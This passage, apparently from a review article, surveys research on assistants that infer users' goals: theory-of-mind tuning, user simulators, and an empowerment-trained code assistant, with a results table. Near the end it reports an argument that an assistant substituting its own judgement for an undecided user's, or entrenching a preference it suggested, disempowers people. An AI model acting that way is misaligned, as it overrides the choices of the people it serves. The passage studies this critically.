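Other results are less favourable. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested four ways to make language models better at reasoning about mental states. All four had raised scores on written tests of this ability, but none significantly improved conversations about maths, physics, coding or editing, where simulated users had a definite task. With GPT-4o, they did improve emotional support, but when a hundred people compared the models in such conversations, the gains were often too subtle for them to notice.

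The difference arises partly because the correct answer to a maths problem is the same whatever the user values, so a better guess about the user's mind rarely changes what the assistant should say. The right reply to someone who has just lost a job depends much more on what they want from the conversation. Gong and colleagues also tested general skill at reasoning about people, whereas ToM-SWE supplies facts about a particular person.

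Language models are still unreliable at working out unstated goals. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models saw a person's plan and some of that person's goals, and had to name the rest. In one of the best results, a model found 75 per cent of the hidden goals. Models also added goals that the person didn't have, which could cause problems if an assistant acted on them.

Another approach is to train the assistant with simulated users, without an explicit user model. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that 283 participants preferred an assistant trained with a learned user simulator to the original assistant in 58.1 per cent of comparisons. An assistant trained with a language model playing the user did no better than the original (50.6 per cent). As in Overcooked, training with simulated partners helped only when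 those partners were good enough.

### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied empowerment to an assistant that suggests the next piece of code. A programmer typing a predictable line has little influence over the program, because almost anyone would have typed the same thing. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

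To build training examples, the researchers cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how probable each continuation was. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next three words each have a probability of 0.95. Their combined probability is 0.86, so they stay in. If the fourth word has a probability of 0.5, the total drops to 0.43, so the suggestion ends after the third word. The assistant then learns to produce suggestions like these. The method doesn't need user ratings or a description of what the programmer is trying to build.

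Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Both used the same small language model.

| Measure | Trained to empower | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

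The preference and the differences in acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Participants also tended to find the empowering assistant's suggestions more relevant, but that difference could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that an assistant should hold back when it can't tell what comes next, though Ellis and colleagues tested only competitive programming problems. The ordinary assistant also didn't model the user, so the study doesn't show that holding back is better than finding out what the programmer wants.

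The method also involves more inference than its name suggests, because it predicts what code a programmer will probably write next, although it does so from what programmers usually do. ToM-SWE makes predictions about one particular developer, which should help most at the decision points where the empowering assistant stops. No study appears to have compared the two approaches with the same users.

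### From a shared goal to an unsettled one

When the person and the agent already share a known goal, the agent gains nothing by inferring the person's values. It may still need to predict the person's movements, and training with varied partners has worked best with real people in this setting. Designers should check that the goal is shared, though, because people may have preferences of their own, as some volunteers did in Distant Tomato.

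When there are only a few possible goals and the agent's list includes the true one, the evidence favours explicit inference. Du and colleagues' simulated person always reached the goal when it was one of two candidates, and did so faster than with the empowering assistant. Fern and colleagues' assistants, which considered eight possible recipes, also worked well with real people. If the list might omit the true goal, the agent needs a way to detect the omission and a useful fallback. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment would have freed the people whom goal inference had trapped. Training with partners who have different preferences, as in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, is another option if the agent's reward includes what its partner wants.

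An agent can't list every possible goal when goals are open-ended, but it can still infer a great deal if it has learned what people usually want. AssistanceZero did this for houses, and ToM-SWE's profiles seem to do it for developers. Both had recordings of people doing similar work. When such data is scarce, or a wrong guess would be hard to undo, the results from Lunar Lander and the coding study support taking steps that help with most goals and leaving the rest to the person.

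The hardest case is someone who hasn't yet decided what they want, because the formula for the value of learning θ assumes that θ already exists. If an undecided cook goes along with the agent's first guess, the agent may treat this as confirmation and grow steadily more confident in a preference it created. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, argues that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for theirs can disempower them even if it is trying to help.

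Keeping options open is most attractive when the person is undecided, because they may soon need those options. The agent can fetch the pot, prepare the ingredients that both soups share and describe the alternatives before anyone commits to one. But this advice rests mainly on argument, because the people in the Lunar Lander and coding studies had definite goals (landing the craft and passing the tests). A study of undecided people would need to randomize the assistant's first suggestion and check later whether it had determined their choice and whether they were still happy with that choice.
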